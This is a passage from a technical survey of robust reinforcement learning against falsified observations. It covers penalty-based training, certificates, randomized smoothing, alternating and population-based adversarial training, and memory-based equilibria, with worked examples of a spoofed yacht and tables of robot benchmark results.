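| WocaR without SA | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| SA, automatic weight | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
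| RADIAL + SA, automatic weight | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

So the 2020 penalty does well against learned adversaries on HalfCheetah, moderately on Hopper and badly on Walker2d. On Walker2d, the agent trained with the penalty earned a reward of 803 under the robust Sarsa attack but only 401 under the learned adversary, which is less than the 804 that the previous section's undefended agent earned under its strongest attack.

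The Walker2d result may reflect how Andam and colleagues chose their agents more than the effect of the penalty. They first kept the agents with the highest natural reward, which favours light penalties. Their SA agent earned 6,129 without an attack, far more than the two penalised Walker2d agents of 2020. The row for WocaR without SA is also unfair to the published method, which includes a version of the penalty. The row below it is closer to that method.

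Adding the penalty improved the worst result of both RADIAL and WocaR on all three robots. WocaR's natural reward fell by 16 per cent on HalfCheetah, 5 per cent on Hopper and 25 per cent on Walker2d. RADIAL's rose on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and fell on Hopper. The table has no undefended agent, so it can't show how much natural reward is lost in total by making an agent robust. Each entry is for a single agent, the one that did best under attack in a search over settings.

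Andam and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for combining WocaR with the penalty too, but it doesn't work. They bound the loss by

−(1/(1 − β)) × (average worst-case advantage) + 2 × (the SA bound).

By the performance difference lemma, the first term equals minus the loss. The inequality is therefore "loss ≤ −loss + 2 × SA bound", which simplifies to the SA bound itself. The support for the combination with WocaR is experimental.

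The last two rows come from their own method. Normally a designer finds the penalty weight by trial and error and keeps it fixed. Here the designer sets the largest share of the return that the agent may lose to an attack, and the program raises the weight while its estimated bound on the loss exceeds that share and lowers it otherwise. This does not guarantee that the loss stays within that share. The Hopper agent in the SA version had a tolerance of 20 per cent but lost 53 per cent of its reward under attack. The estimate uses the largest reward seen so far, leaves out some terms of the bound, and concerns discounted return, whereas the table reports undiscounted reward.

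Training one of these agents took two to three hours, and attacking it took about 1,380 CPU-hours.

### Reducing the largest Bellman error

For agents that learn Q-values, Li and colleagues, who introduced the ISA-MDP, change how training measures error. The Bellman error at (s, a) is the difference between Q(s, a) and the value that the Bellman equation implies, which is the expected reward plus β times the best Q-value in the next state. Ordinary training reduces the average squared error over the states in a batch. Li and colleagues argue for the infinity norm, which is the largest error over all states and actions. (In H-infinity control, the infinity refers to the largest gain over frequencies.)

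A low average error can hide the errors that an adversary exploits. If a network has no error on 999 inputs and an error of 30 on the last one, the average absolute error is only 0.03. An Atari screen with slightly altered pixels never occurs in normal play, so ordinary training gives it no weight, but an adversary can show the network such a screen at every step.

A small maximum Bellman error, on the other hand, constrains the agent's choices in every state. If the error is at most δ, Q differs from the optimal Q\* by at most δ/(1 − β). With δ = 0.01 and β = 0.99, the difference is at most 1, so the agent picks the best action wherever that action's optimal Q-value exceeds every other action's by more than 2. In an ISA-MDP, that action is also optimal under attack, which is consistent with the small gap between natural and attack reward that Li and colleagues found on Atari games.

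In practice the program can only approach this objective, because it can't check every input and the largest error in a batch may not be the largest overall. The argument also depends on the ISA-MDP's assumption about which observations the adversary may show the agent.

### Certifying one action

A certificate is a proof that covers every false observation in a set, including ones that no attack has found. Convex relaxation provides one for a DQN agent. For each action a other than the chosen action a\*, it computes an upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) over B(s). If none of the bounds is positive, no observation in B(s) can change the action.

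Zhang and colleagues report the share of steps at which this test succeeded for their Atari agents, at one grey level:

| Game | Trained with relaxation: certified | Trained with gradient steps: certified | Trained with gradient steps: natural / attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 0% | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 100% | 0% | 33.9 / 23.7 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 0% | 1,245 / 1,006 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 0% | 34,032 / 20,402 |

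The agent trained with gradient steps won every point in Pong under attack, yet the test certified none of its actions. The agent may well be robust, but the relaxation gives loose bounds for its network. Training on those bounds tightens them, which explains much of the gap between the columns.

Certifying individual actions does not certify the total reward, because at any step where the test fails, the adversary may have a choice of actions, each leading to a different future. With n such steps and m possible actions at each, the evaluator would have to run mⁿ episodes to find the worst one. At BankHeist's certification rate, a 1,000-step episode has 16 uncertified steps, which means 65,536 episodes if there are two possible actions at each. At RoadRunner's rate, it has 525 uncertified steps, which means about 10¹⁵⁸ episodes. Even for Pong, the certificate covers only the starting positions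 in the test.

For robots with continuous actions, the relaxation bounds how much the action can change, but bounding the reward would also require a model of the robot.

CARRL, a method by Lütjens, Everett and How, uses the bounds while the agent is running. It computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over a ball of radius ε around the observation, then takes the action with the highest lower bound (described in Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*). Suppose that at the harbour mouth, turning left has a Q-value of 9 at the reported position but only 2 at the worst position in the ball, while slowing down has 7 and 6. An ordinary agent would turn left, but CARRL slows down, with a certified value of 6.

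This is the same min-max choice as in the control sections, but it uses a learned Q instead of the value function and one reading instead of the whole record. It works with an existing DQN agent without retraining. But the figure of 6 depends on the accuracy of the learned Q, which is also computed as if observations were true from the next step on.

### Certifying total reward by adding noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the rapid growth in the number of possible futures by changing the agent so that it adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to each observation before acting. An adversary's shift then only moves the mean of the distribution of noisy observations. If the shift is small compared with σ, the original and shifted distributions overlap so much that the agent's behaviour can't change greatly.

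Kumar and colleagues turned this into a certificate for a whole episode in 2021, under the name policy smoothing. The budget ε limits the combined size of all shifts, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. If an undisturbed smoothed agent achieves some result with probability p, then under any such attack it still does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The difficulty is that an adversary can watch the episode and decide later shifts accordingly. Kumar and colleagues proved that this gains it nothing in the worst case, because an adversary that spends the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation is already as dangerous.

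Suppose a crew following a smoothed policy reaches the harbour in 95 per cent of undisturbed voyages. The certificate guarantees a success rate of at least 74 per cent when ε equals σ, 36 per cent when ε is twice σ, and 9 per cent when ε is three times σ. Applying the formula to the probability that the total reward exceeds each possible threshold gives a bound on expected reward.

The probabilities are estimated from sampled episodes, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, which Li, Panda and Xiang set at 99 per cent. At that confidence, with 10,000 episodes, a standard inequality requires subtracting about 0.016 from the estimated probability.

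The per-episode budget limits the adversary much more tightly than the SA-MDP's per-step budget. On Hopper, an adversary that changes each of 11 numbers by 0.075 at every one of 1,000 steps uses a combined budget of 0.075 × √11,000, or about 7.9. To keep ε/σ at 1, the agent would need to add noise of standard deviation 7.9 to observations that normally vary by about 1, which would hide almost all the information in them. Smoothing therefore suits adversaries that act rarely or make very small changes.

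CROP, a 2022 framework by Fan Wu and colleagues, certifies both single actions and total reward. For single actions it averages the Q-values over the noise. If the averages are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the quantity Φ⁻¹(Q) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. An action with an average of 0.8 therefore stays ahead of one with 0.6 for any shift smaller than

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(0.8) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)] ≈ 0.29σ,

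which is 2.9 metres for noise of 10 metres. For total reward, CROP offers a smoothing bound on whole episodes and also a search through the action changes that remain possible at each step. The search gives tighter bounds where few steps are in doubt, but it runs into the same growth in the number of episodes when many are.

Later work extends these certificates to other budgets. Li, Panda and Xiang build on ReCePS, a 2024 method by Mu and colleagues, to certify a risk-averse criterion that Whittle used for control, the logarithm of an average exponential. Their simplest bound on the total variation distance between attacked and undisturbed episodes is 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. When ε = σ this is 0.38, so it guarantees the crew above only 57 per cent, compared with 74 per cent from the sharper formula.

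They found that agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary agents, especially for large budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered the bounds again. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, they used noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and budgets up to 1. At a budget of 0.2 the total variation bound is already 0.95, so the certified bound depends almost entirely on the worst episodes. Risk-averse training improves those episodes, which may explain the result.

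### What each kind of evidence covers

| | Reward under attack | Action certificate | Smoothing certificate | H-infinity bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Upper limit on worst-case reward | The action can't change at this step | Lower limit on worst-case reward, with stated confidence | Limit on output energy per unit of disturbance energy |
| Covers | The attacks tried | All of B(s) at the states tested | Every adversary within one total budget | Every disturbance of finite energy |
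| Requires | Runs of the agent | The network's parameters | Many runs with added noise | The plant's equations |

The true worst-case reward lies between the first column and the third, so the evaluator knows it approximately when the two are close. A large gap means that either the attacks are weak or the certificate is loose, and the numbers alone don't show which.

The H-infinity bound loosens as the disturbance grows but applies to disturbances of any size, whereas a smoothing certificate is useful up to a few multiples of σ and then guarantees only the worst possible reward. The H-infinity bound also covers wind and current, while these certificates cover only false observations. If the sea is rougher than it was when the evaluator sampled the episodes, the smoothing certificate no longer applies, even if the receiver's readings have not been falsified.

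In return, smoothing doesn't need the ship's equations. It works for any simulator and any network, including those for which nobody could write down a Riccati equation.

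## Training the agent and a learned adversary together

Adversarial training prepares an agent for false observations by including some in its training. It is a common defence for image classifiers, but when Zhang and colleagues tried it with PPO in 2020, using the lowest-V attack, it produced much worse agents. The table gives natural reward and the reward under the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | Usual training | Half of the steps attacked | All steps attacked |
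|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 |

These agents had hardly learned the task. DQN agents on Atari games kept more of their natural reward but gained no robustness. The Pong agent trained with half of its frames under attack scored 10 when tested without an adversary and still lost every point when tested with one.

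The choice of attack explains part of this. The lowest-V attack is poor at finding harmful observations, so learning to resist it gives little protection against stronger attacks. The attack also depends on the agent's own value network, so it keeps changing while the agent learns to resist it.

A strong attack can also remove the reward that the agent learns from. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent that can't solve the task under attack gets no feedback to help it improve. This would fit the near-zero rewards in the table, although the 2020 experiments didn't test it.

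Simple adversarial training does not always cause this collapse. A Hopper agent that Zhang and colleagues trained against a critic-based attack in 2021 kept a natural reward of 2,755. But its reward under attack was 291, less than half the 636 of an undefended agent. The method may therefore fail in two ways, by ruining the agent or by teaching it to resist only a weak opponent.

### Alternating training

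The 2021 paper replaces the fixed recipe for attacks with an adversary that learns alongside the agent. The method is called ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries:

1. Freeze the agent. Run it on observations that the adversary perturbs, and update the adversary with PPO, using minus the agent's reward.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the agent on perturbed observations again, and update the agent with PPO, using its own reward.
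3. Repeat until the training budget runs out.

In the experiments, each step used one batch of experience, so neither player trained for long against a fixed opponent. The agent's networks received only the false observations, even for estimating values. Giving them the true states during training made the results worse.

In the first step, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. In the second, the frozen adversary follows a fixed rule, so the agent faces a POMDP and memory can help. In the grid world where the learned adversary repeatedly drove an optimal agent into a trap, a POMDP solver found a policy with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward against that adversary. Such solvers can't handle a simulated robot, so Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that carries a summary of earlier inputs from step to step.

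They trained 21 agents per method, ranked them by robustness and reported the median one. They then tested each reported agent against six kinds of attack, including 100 to 200 newly trained adversaries. The table gives natural reward and the lowest reward under attack.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
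| PPO with LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| Penalty on action changes | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

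Memory alone helped little, because an agent trained without an adversary does not learn to use its memory against one. ATLA with memory did better than ATLA without it on all four robots. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory beat the penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their own figures the penalty did better on both.

Combining ATLA, an LSTM and the penalty gave the best results on every robot, though on Walker2d the lead over ATLA with LSTM was 20 points, far less than the variation between episodes. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, while the adversary is trained to find mistakes that would remain even in a perfectly smooth policy. On Hopper, the penalty alone did not match ATLA at any weight tested, and the largest weight reduced natural reward to 1,436.

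ATLA without the penalty did worst on Ant, which has 111 observation variables. An adversary that must choose 111 changes at every step is hard to train, so the agent probably trained against a weak one. Sun and colleagues' director-and-actor adversary reduces this problem. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes alternating training with this adversary as the most robust of the alternating methods.

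### Why taking turns may not settle

Alternating training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Suppose a spoofer can shift the yacht's reported offset by any v between −1 and 1, in units of 100 metres. The crew subtracts an assumed error c from the reading and corrects the rest. The yacht then ends at offset c − v, and the cost is (c − v)².

If the spoofer uses v = 1, the crew's best reply is c = 1, which brings the cost to 0. The spoofer then switches to v = −1, which raises the cost to 4. The crew replies with c = −1, and the spoofer returns to v = 1. The cycle repeats forever because each player responds only to the other's current choice. It never reaches the crew's best choice, c = 0, which guarantees a cost of 1.

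Smaller steps help in this example. If the crew moves only a tenth of the way towards its best reply each time, c approaches 0 and then stays within 0.1 of it, so the guaranteed cost is at most 1.21. The short turns in ATLA may have a similar effect, but this argument doesn't apply there because a neural network's reward is not a simple parabola.

Zhang and colleagues say that training reliably converged on their robots, though more slowly than without an adversary. They also attacked the agents with LSTM and penalty at five points during training, using robust Sarsa:

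| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, reward under attack | 716 | 631 | 1,089 | 3,181 | 2,244 |
| Walker2d, reward under attack | 882 | 1,744 | 739 | 2,550 | 3,239 |

The trend is upwards, but Walker2d lost more than half of its robustness between 40 and 60 per cent, and Hopper lost almost a third at the end. Cycling or the ordinary instability of PPO could cause such drops. The last agent is not always the most robust, so designers should keep earlier versions and test them too.

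### Training against a population

One remedy for cycling is to train against all earlier opponents instead of only the latest. The method of Liang and colleagues, GRAD, adapts a 2017 algorithm called policy space response oracles. It keeps a growing set of agents and a growing set of adversaries:

1. Run every agent against every adversary and record the average rewards in a table.
2. Treat the table as a zero-sum game and find its equilibrium, which assigns a probability to each agent and each adversary.
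3. Train a new agent against adversaries drawn with these probabilities, and a new adversary against agents drawn in the same way.
4. Add both to their sets and repeat.

In the yacht example, the crew starts at c = 1 and the spoofer at v = 1. The first round adds the spoofer v = −1, and the second adds the crew c = −1. At equilibrium, each side now plays 1 or −1 with probability ½. Against a spoofer who picks 1 or −1 at random, the crew's best choice is c = 0, which the third round adds. The crew finds this correct answer because it has to prepare for both spoofers at once.

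Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length and there are finitely many actions. Until the mixture is an approximate equilibrium, at least one player has a better reply that is not yet in its set. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must end.

The proof guarantees little about speed, because in the worst case the sets must contain every deterministic policy. Ten observations and four actions already allow about a million memoryless policies. The proof also assumes that each training run finds a nearly best reply, which nobody can check for a neural network. In addition, the robots in the experiments have continuous actions.

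### Perturbations that change smoothly

GRAD's second new feature is its adversary. An ordinary budget ε lets the adversary push a reading fully to the right at one step and fully to the left at the next. Liang and colleagues argue that real disturbances, such as wind, are more consistent, and that preparing for impossible ones makes an agent too cautious. They therefore also limit how much the perturbation may change between steps, usually to ε/5, so it needs at least ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other. The team on the yacht in 2013 also moved the reported position gradually.

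Against an agent trained with WocaR, the attack became less effective as this restriction loosened. The worst perturbation in a larger set can't be less harmful than the worst in a smaller set, so the adversary's training must have failed to find it. Testing with only the unrestricted adversary would have overestimated the agent's robustness.

The experiments used five simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and reported the median of ten training runs. Under smoothly changing attacks on observations, GRAD's reward was on average 45 per cent higher than that of the strongest competing method. One competitor alternated training with a smoothly changing two-part adversary, so GRAD's advantage doesn't come only from training against the right kind of attack. GRAD also led when the adversary perturbed observations and actions together, by at least 10 per cent on every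 robot when the perturbations changed smoothly. Without attacks, its reward was about the same as its competitors'.

But GRAD trained for 10 to 20 million steps, compared with 2 to 10 million for the ATLA baselines, so some of the 45 per cent may come from the extra experience. A comparison with equal numbers of steps would show how much the population contributes.

### Choosing a policy at test time

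All the methods so far prepare the agent for the strongest adversary, so it may do poorly when the attack is weak or absent. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) instead builds a finite population of non-dominated policies during training, one after another. The agent then uses them to adapt to the attacker it meets at test time.

A policy is dominated if some alternative is at least as good against every attacker and better against at least one. The HalfCheetah results above illustrate this with two cases, no attack and the strongest attack. The agent with ATLA, LSTM and penalty (6,157 / 4,806) dominates the agent trained with only the penalty (3,632 / 3,028), so there is no reason to keep the latter. The undefended agent (7,117 / −660) isn't dominated, because no other agent earns as much when there is no attack.

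With the two remaining agents, an operator could start with the robust one and switch to the undefended one if the readings seem genuine. But an attacker can wait for this switch. A spoofer who behaves for a week and then attacks would meet the undefended agent, which loses 7,777 points in a single episode, while each episode without an attack gained only 960. Adapting helps when attackers are consistent or the agent has many episodes in which to correct a wrong choice. When a single wreck is unrecoverable, the worst-case policy is still better.

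### Training without extra experience

Alternating training needs separate experience for the agent and the adversary. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, ATLA trained for 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for PPO. ATLA also relies on on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which discard each batch of experience after brief use. Off-policy algorithms need less new experience because they reuse old experience, but the adversary's old experience was collected against an agent that has since changed.

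Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, avoid training the adversary by reinforcement learning at all. They prove that its value function is the agent's worst-case value function with the sign reversed. If Q(s, a) is the agent's value for action a in the true state s, with later observations also under attack, then showing ŝ leaves the agent with

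q(ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a).

The adversary is trained to minimize q(ŝ), which can be computed from the agent's critic. The data used to learn Q remain valid when the policy changes, because they contain the true states and the actions actually taken.

The method also penalizes the adversary for departing from random noise, instead of having it always choose the worst ŝ. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence weighted by k, and a term that rewards randomness in the agent's actions is left out, the best adversary shows each ŝ in B(s) with probability proportional to exp(−q(ŝ)/k).

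Suppose the spoofer can show either of two readings, which leave the crew with values of 10 and 4. It shows the worse reading 95 per cent of the time at k = 2 and 57 per cent of the time at k = 20. A designer can therefore move gradually from random noise to the worst case by lowering k.

Nakanishi and colleagues combine this with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, and report that both of their versions are robust and sample-efficient. The method depends heavily on the critic because errors in Q distort both the agent's policy and its imagined adversary. In ATLA, the adversary learns from the actual effects of its perturbations.

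### Attacks that leave enough reward to learn from

ATLA and GRAD raise ε gradually or train the adversary slowly, but they use the same final budget everywhere. Schott and colleagues object that the right attack strength depends on the situation. An agent on open ground can recover from almost any false reading, but on a narrow bridge the same perturbation may make crossing impossible, even for a policy designed for that attack. If another route exists, the agent should learn to avoid the bridge. If there is no other route, the agent learns nothing from full-strength attacks there.

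Their rule limits the attack by the reward that remains attainable. Let N be the value of an action with no attack and W its value under the worst attack, in both cases for a policy that plays optimally in those conditions. An attack is α-reward-preserving if the best policy against it can still achieve at least

W + α(N − W).

If N = 10, W = 2 and α = 0.3, the agent must still be able to attain a value of at least 4.4 under the attack. At α = 0, every attack in the allowed set meets this condition, and at α = 1, the attack can't reduce the attainable value at all.

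The fraction α also determines how much ordinary reward the agent should give up for safety. The agent prefers a safer action roughly when the gain in W exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in N. For the agent to give up 1 unit of ordinary reward, the worst-case gain must exceed about 0.43 at α = 0.3 and 2.33 at α = 0.7.

In a small grid world, an agent trained with a standard robust method never went to the goal because of the danger, while one trained with α = 0.3 reached it. The adversary in this example changed the agent's movements, but the definition also covers adversaries that change its observations. For neural networks, a learned critic estimates the return at each attack strength, and the program uses these estimates to choose the strength in each situation. Schott and colleagues report that agents trained with intermediate values of α withstood a wide range of strengths and kept their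 ordinary performance. These agents did better than agents trained with a fixed or random strength.

A real spoofer will attack at full strength at the harbour mouth, so these attacks, which are weakened there, are suitable for training but not for testing. An agent trained on them may still fail under full attacks. The aim is for it to at least learn to steer through the harbour mouth, which the 2020 Hopper agents suggest can't be taken for granted.

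### Drones under falsified satellite positions

A curriculum also keeps early training manageable by raising the difficulty in stages. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) applies one to a simulated drone that must reach a target while avoiding moving obstacles. The drone gets its own position by satellite navigation and the obstacles' positions by radio. Its policy sets how strongly the target attracts it and the obstacles repel it.

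Training starts with an agent that is already robust to disturbed actions and exposes it to increasingly strong gradient-based perturbations of its observations. The agent might forget what it learned at earlier stages, so training keeps the distribution of its temporal-difference errors close to that of the previous stage. The temporal-difference error, r + βV(s′) − V(s), measures how much one step of experience differs from what the agent's value estimates predict.

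The tests used satellite spoofing that the agent had not encountered before. When the false position followed a fixed pattern, the new agent completed about 99 to 100 per cent of its missions, compared with 20 to 24 per cent for the best competing robust method. An undefended agent did better than that robust method, though much worse than the new agent. Training for one kind of disturbance can therefore make an agent perform worse under another. When the spoofing was designed to steer the drone towards obstacles, the new agent earned the highest reward and reduced the median number of steps to finish by up to 22 per cent.

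This study is the closest of these to the yacht, but its spoofing patterns come from the designers rather than a trained adversary, so its success rates don't estimate the worst case. Panda and colleagues prove a bound on the loss under a new attack, provided that the attack's errors are distributed much like those in the last training stage. An operator can't know in advance whether an attack will meet this condition.

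### The learned adversary as an H-infinity disturbance

The learned adversary resembles the disturbance w in an H-infinity game. In both settings, the opponent's objective is exactly opposite to the controller's, and the designer wants a controller that does well in the worst case, against the opponent's best reply. An observation adversary corresponds to the part of w that enters the readings. In RARL, a 2017 method by Pinto and colleagues, the learned opponent acts on the environment, like the part of w that acts on the plant. The H-infinity opponent does both at once, and its closest equivalent among the methods here is GRAD's adversary, which perturbs observations and actions together.

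The penalty of Nakanishi and colleagues resembles the H-infinity penalty γ²‖w‖². With the formula above, the crew's value under attack is −k times the logarithm of the average of exp(−q/k), the same kind of criterion as Whittle's. But the H-infinity penalty grows with the size of the false offset, while theirs grows as the opponent becomes more predictable. Within B(s), their penalty doesn't depend on the offset's size.

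In the yacht example, replacing the spoofer's limit with an H-infinity penalty gives the payoff (c − v)² − γ²v². For every γ above 1, c = 0 and v = 0 form a saddle point. In alternating training, the spoofer's best reply to c is v = −c/(γ² − 1) and the crew's best reply is c = v, so each full round multiplies c by −1/(γ² − 1). At γ = 2 the factor is −⅓ and the players quickly settle at 0. At γ = 1.2 it is −2.27, and each reply overshoots further than the last, although the saddle point still exists. If the crew moves only a tenth of the way toward its best reply each round, the factor at γ = 1.2 becomes 0.67 and the process converges.

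A penalty can therefore remove the endless cycle, but having the players take full turns finds the solution only when γ is above √2. H-infinity design for a linear plant doesn't need this process, because the Riccati equations give both players' strategies directly.

The H-infinity bound covers every disturbance of finite energy, whereas training covers only the adversaries that the agent met, so experiments have to test how well the agent does against others. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to train more than a hundred new adversaries against each finished agent, even though every ATLA agent had trained with an adversary throughout.

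## Agents and adversaries that use the history of observations

Most of the agents described so far choose each action from the latest observation alone. The recurrent agents trained with ATLA could also use earlier observations, but they learned to do so against the particular adversaries they faced in training, so their results don't show how close they came to the best policy with memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues compute that policy for small problems, together with the adversary that best counters it.

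Memory helps an agent because earlier observations can rule out some of the states that the latest one allows. Suppose a spoofer can shift the yacht's reported position by up to 100 metres, and the yacht can drift at most 20 metres between readings. A reading of 80 metres to the right means that the yacht is between 20 metres left and 180 metres right, so by the next reading it could be anywhere from 40 metres left to 200 metres right. If the next reading is 30 metres to the left, that reading alone puts the yacht between 130 metres left and 70 metres right. Together, the two readings leave only the positions from 40 metres left to 70 metres right, a range of 110 metres instead of 200.

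An adversary with memory knows what it has shown the agent and how the agent responded. It can therefore work out which positions the agent still considers possible and choose readings that prolong the most damaging confusion between them. Memory gives the adversary no advantage against an agent without memory, as in the original SA-MDP.

### No policy is best from every start

Even if the agent has memory, no policy in the three-state example is best from every starting state. The proof by Kaplowitz and colleagues compares S1, which the agent should leave, with S3, where it should stay.

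A policy that was best from every state would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, as always staying does, and at least 50 from S1, as the coin toss does. It would have to do so even when the adversary always shows the true state, so an agent that starts in S1 and sees S1 at every step must leave at some point. Let n be the first step at which the policy gives leaving a positive probability when the agent has seen only S1.

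Now suppose the agent starts in S3 and the adversary shows it S1 for n steps. The agent's record is the same as before, so it stays until step n and then leaves S3 with positive probability. Its expected reward from S3 is therefore below 100, which contradicts the requirement. The agent can't distinguish two situations that produce the same record, however long its memory is.

### An equilibrium for a given start

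The difficulty disappears once the designer fixes the probabilities of the starting states. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that some policy then does at least as well against its worst adversary as any other policy does against its own. A policy has this property exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with some strategy of the adversary.

In a game of N steps, each player has finitely many plans, where a plan specifies an action for every record the player might have. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a saddle point in which both players choose a plan at random. By Kuhn's theorem, each player can instead choose an action at random at each step, provided the players forget nothing. For a game without an end, the proof cuts the game off after N steps and lets N grow. The cutoff changes the total by at most βᴺR_max/(1 − β), which is about 0.004 for β = 0.99, R_max = 1 and N = 1,000.

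Kuhn's theorem doesn't apply to players without memory, and one of the examples in the paper shows what can go wrong.

### A game where the adversary needs its memory

The game has a starting state and three others, called red, green and blue. The agent first chooses action A or B. Action C is also available but carries a penalty of 10 at this point. Action A leads to green or blue with equal probability, and B leads to red or green with equal probability. The adversary then shows the agent a colour, and the agent chooses a final action and receives the reward in the table. The adversary can't disguise the starting state.

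| True state | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Colours the adversary may show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | −2 | 0 | red, green |
| Green | −1 | 2 | −1 | green, blue |
| Blue | −2 | −2 | 0 | blue, red |

Without an adversary, the agent earns 2 in green and 0 elsewhere, which averages 1 for either opening.

An adversary with memory can make its display useless to the agent. After A, it always shows blue, which is allowed in both green and blue. After B, it always shows green, which is allowed in both red and green. Against this adversary, the agent's best final action is B, which earns 2 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of 0. The agent can guarantee this average by ignoring the display and always finishing with B, so the value of the game is 0.

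A memoryless adversary must treat the green state the same way after either opening. If it shows green as green, an agent that opened with A knows the state is green, because blue can't look green. If it shows green as blue, an agent that opened with B knows the state is green, because red can't look blue. The adversary's best strategy is to show the green state as green half the time and blue half the time, while always showing red as green and blue as blue. An agent that opens with A then sees green a quarter of the time and earns 2. It sees blue the rest of the time, when its best action is C, which earns −⅓ on average. Its average total is ¼ × 2 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0.25, and opening with B gives the same.

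Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore give the value as 0.25 when both players are memoryless and 0 when both remember. But 0.25 is only the upper value of the memoryless game, the most the agent can get when the best memoryless adversary commits first. Their memoryless policy for the agent opens with A and then plays A on red, B on green and C on blue. An adversary that shows green as blue and blue as red reduces this policy's average to −1.5, so the policy isn't part of an equilibrium.

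A memoryless agent that commits first can guarantee only 0, even against a memoryless adversary. An adversary with memory can hold every agent to 0. To guarantee 0.25 against every memoryless adversary, the agent has to remember its opening. It can toss a coin between A and B. After A, it finishes with B if it sees green and with C otherwise. After B, it finishes with B if it sees blue and with A otherwise. This works because, whichever colour the adversary shows in the green state, one of the two openings exposes it.

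So an agent with memory earns 0.25 against a memoryless adversary and 0 against one with memory. An evaluator who tests such an agent only against memoryless adversaries will overestimate its robustness. Giving the agent memory never lowers the reward it can guarantee against all adversaries, because the agent can always ignore its memory.

### Solving the game by splitting each step in two

To compute equilibria in general, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable stochastic game. In such a game, one player sees everything and the other sees only observations. Horák and colleagues published a solver for these games in 2023, but it requires both players to move at the same time, whereas the SA-MDP adversary moves first and the agent replies. The conversion turns each step into two half-steps:

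1. In the true state s, the adversary chooses an observation from B(s). The agent has only a dummy action. The game moves to a copy of s, and the agent receives the observation.
2. In the copy of s, the agent chooses its real action and the adversary has only a dummy one. The game moves to the next state with the original probabilities.

The new game has two half-steps for each step of the original, so applying β at every half-step would discount future rewards twice as fast. It therefore uses √β as its discount factor and divides each reward by √β. If β = 0.81, for example, the new factor is 0.9, and a reward in step t has the weight 0.9²ᵗ⁺¹/0.9 = 0.81ᵗ, as in the original game. Strategies in the two games correspond one to one and earn the same total discounted rewards, so any approximate equilibrium of the new game is also an approximate equilibrium of the original.

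The solver treats the value of the game as a function of the agent's belief, the probability of each state given the record. Any fixed strategy has a worst-case value from each state. Because the adversary sees the state, it can choose the most damaging reply for each one separately, so the strategy's value under a belief is the average of these worst-case values, weighted by the belief. At the harbour mouth, suppose a safe entry earns 1 and the crew assigns probability p to the yacht being too far left. If the readings carry no information, turning right earns p on average and turning left earns 1 − p. The value is the larger of the two, a V-shaped function of p with its lowest point, ½, at p = ½.

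Heuristic search value iteration uses this shape to bound the value from below and above. Each strategy found so far gives a straight line, and the highest of these lines is a lower bound. For the upper bound, the solver computes values at selected beliefs and interpolates between them. Each round of search follows the actions and observations that contribute most to the remaining gap and tightens both bounds. The solver stops when the bounds at the starting belief are close enough and returns a strategy for each player. The paper changes the algorithm to restrict each player to its allowed moves.

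The worst-case guarantee on search time gets weaker as the discount factor approaches 1. Kaplowitz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 to approximate short games without discounting, and the search finished far sooner than the worst-case limit.

### Freeway, and the cost of exact solutions

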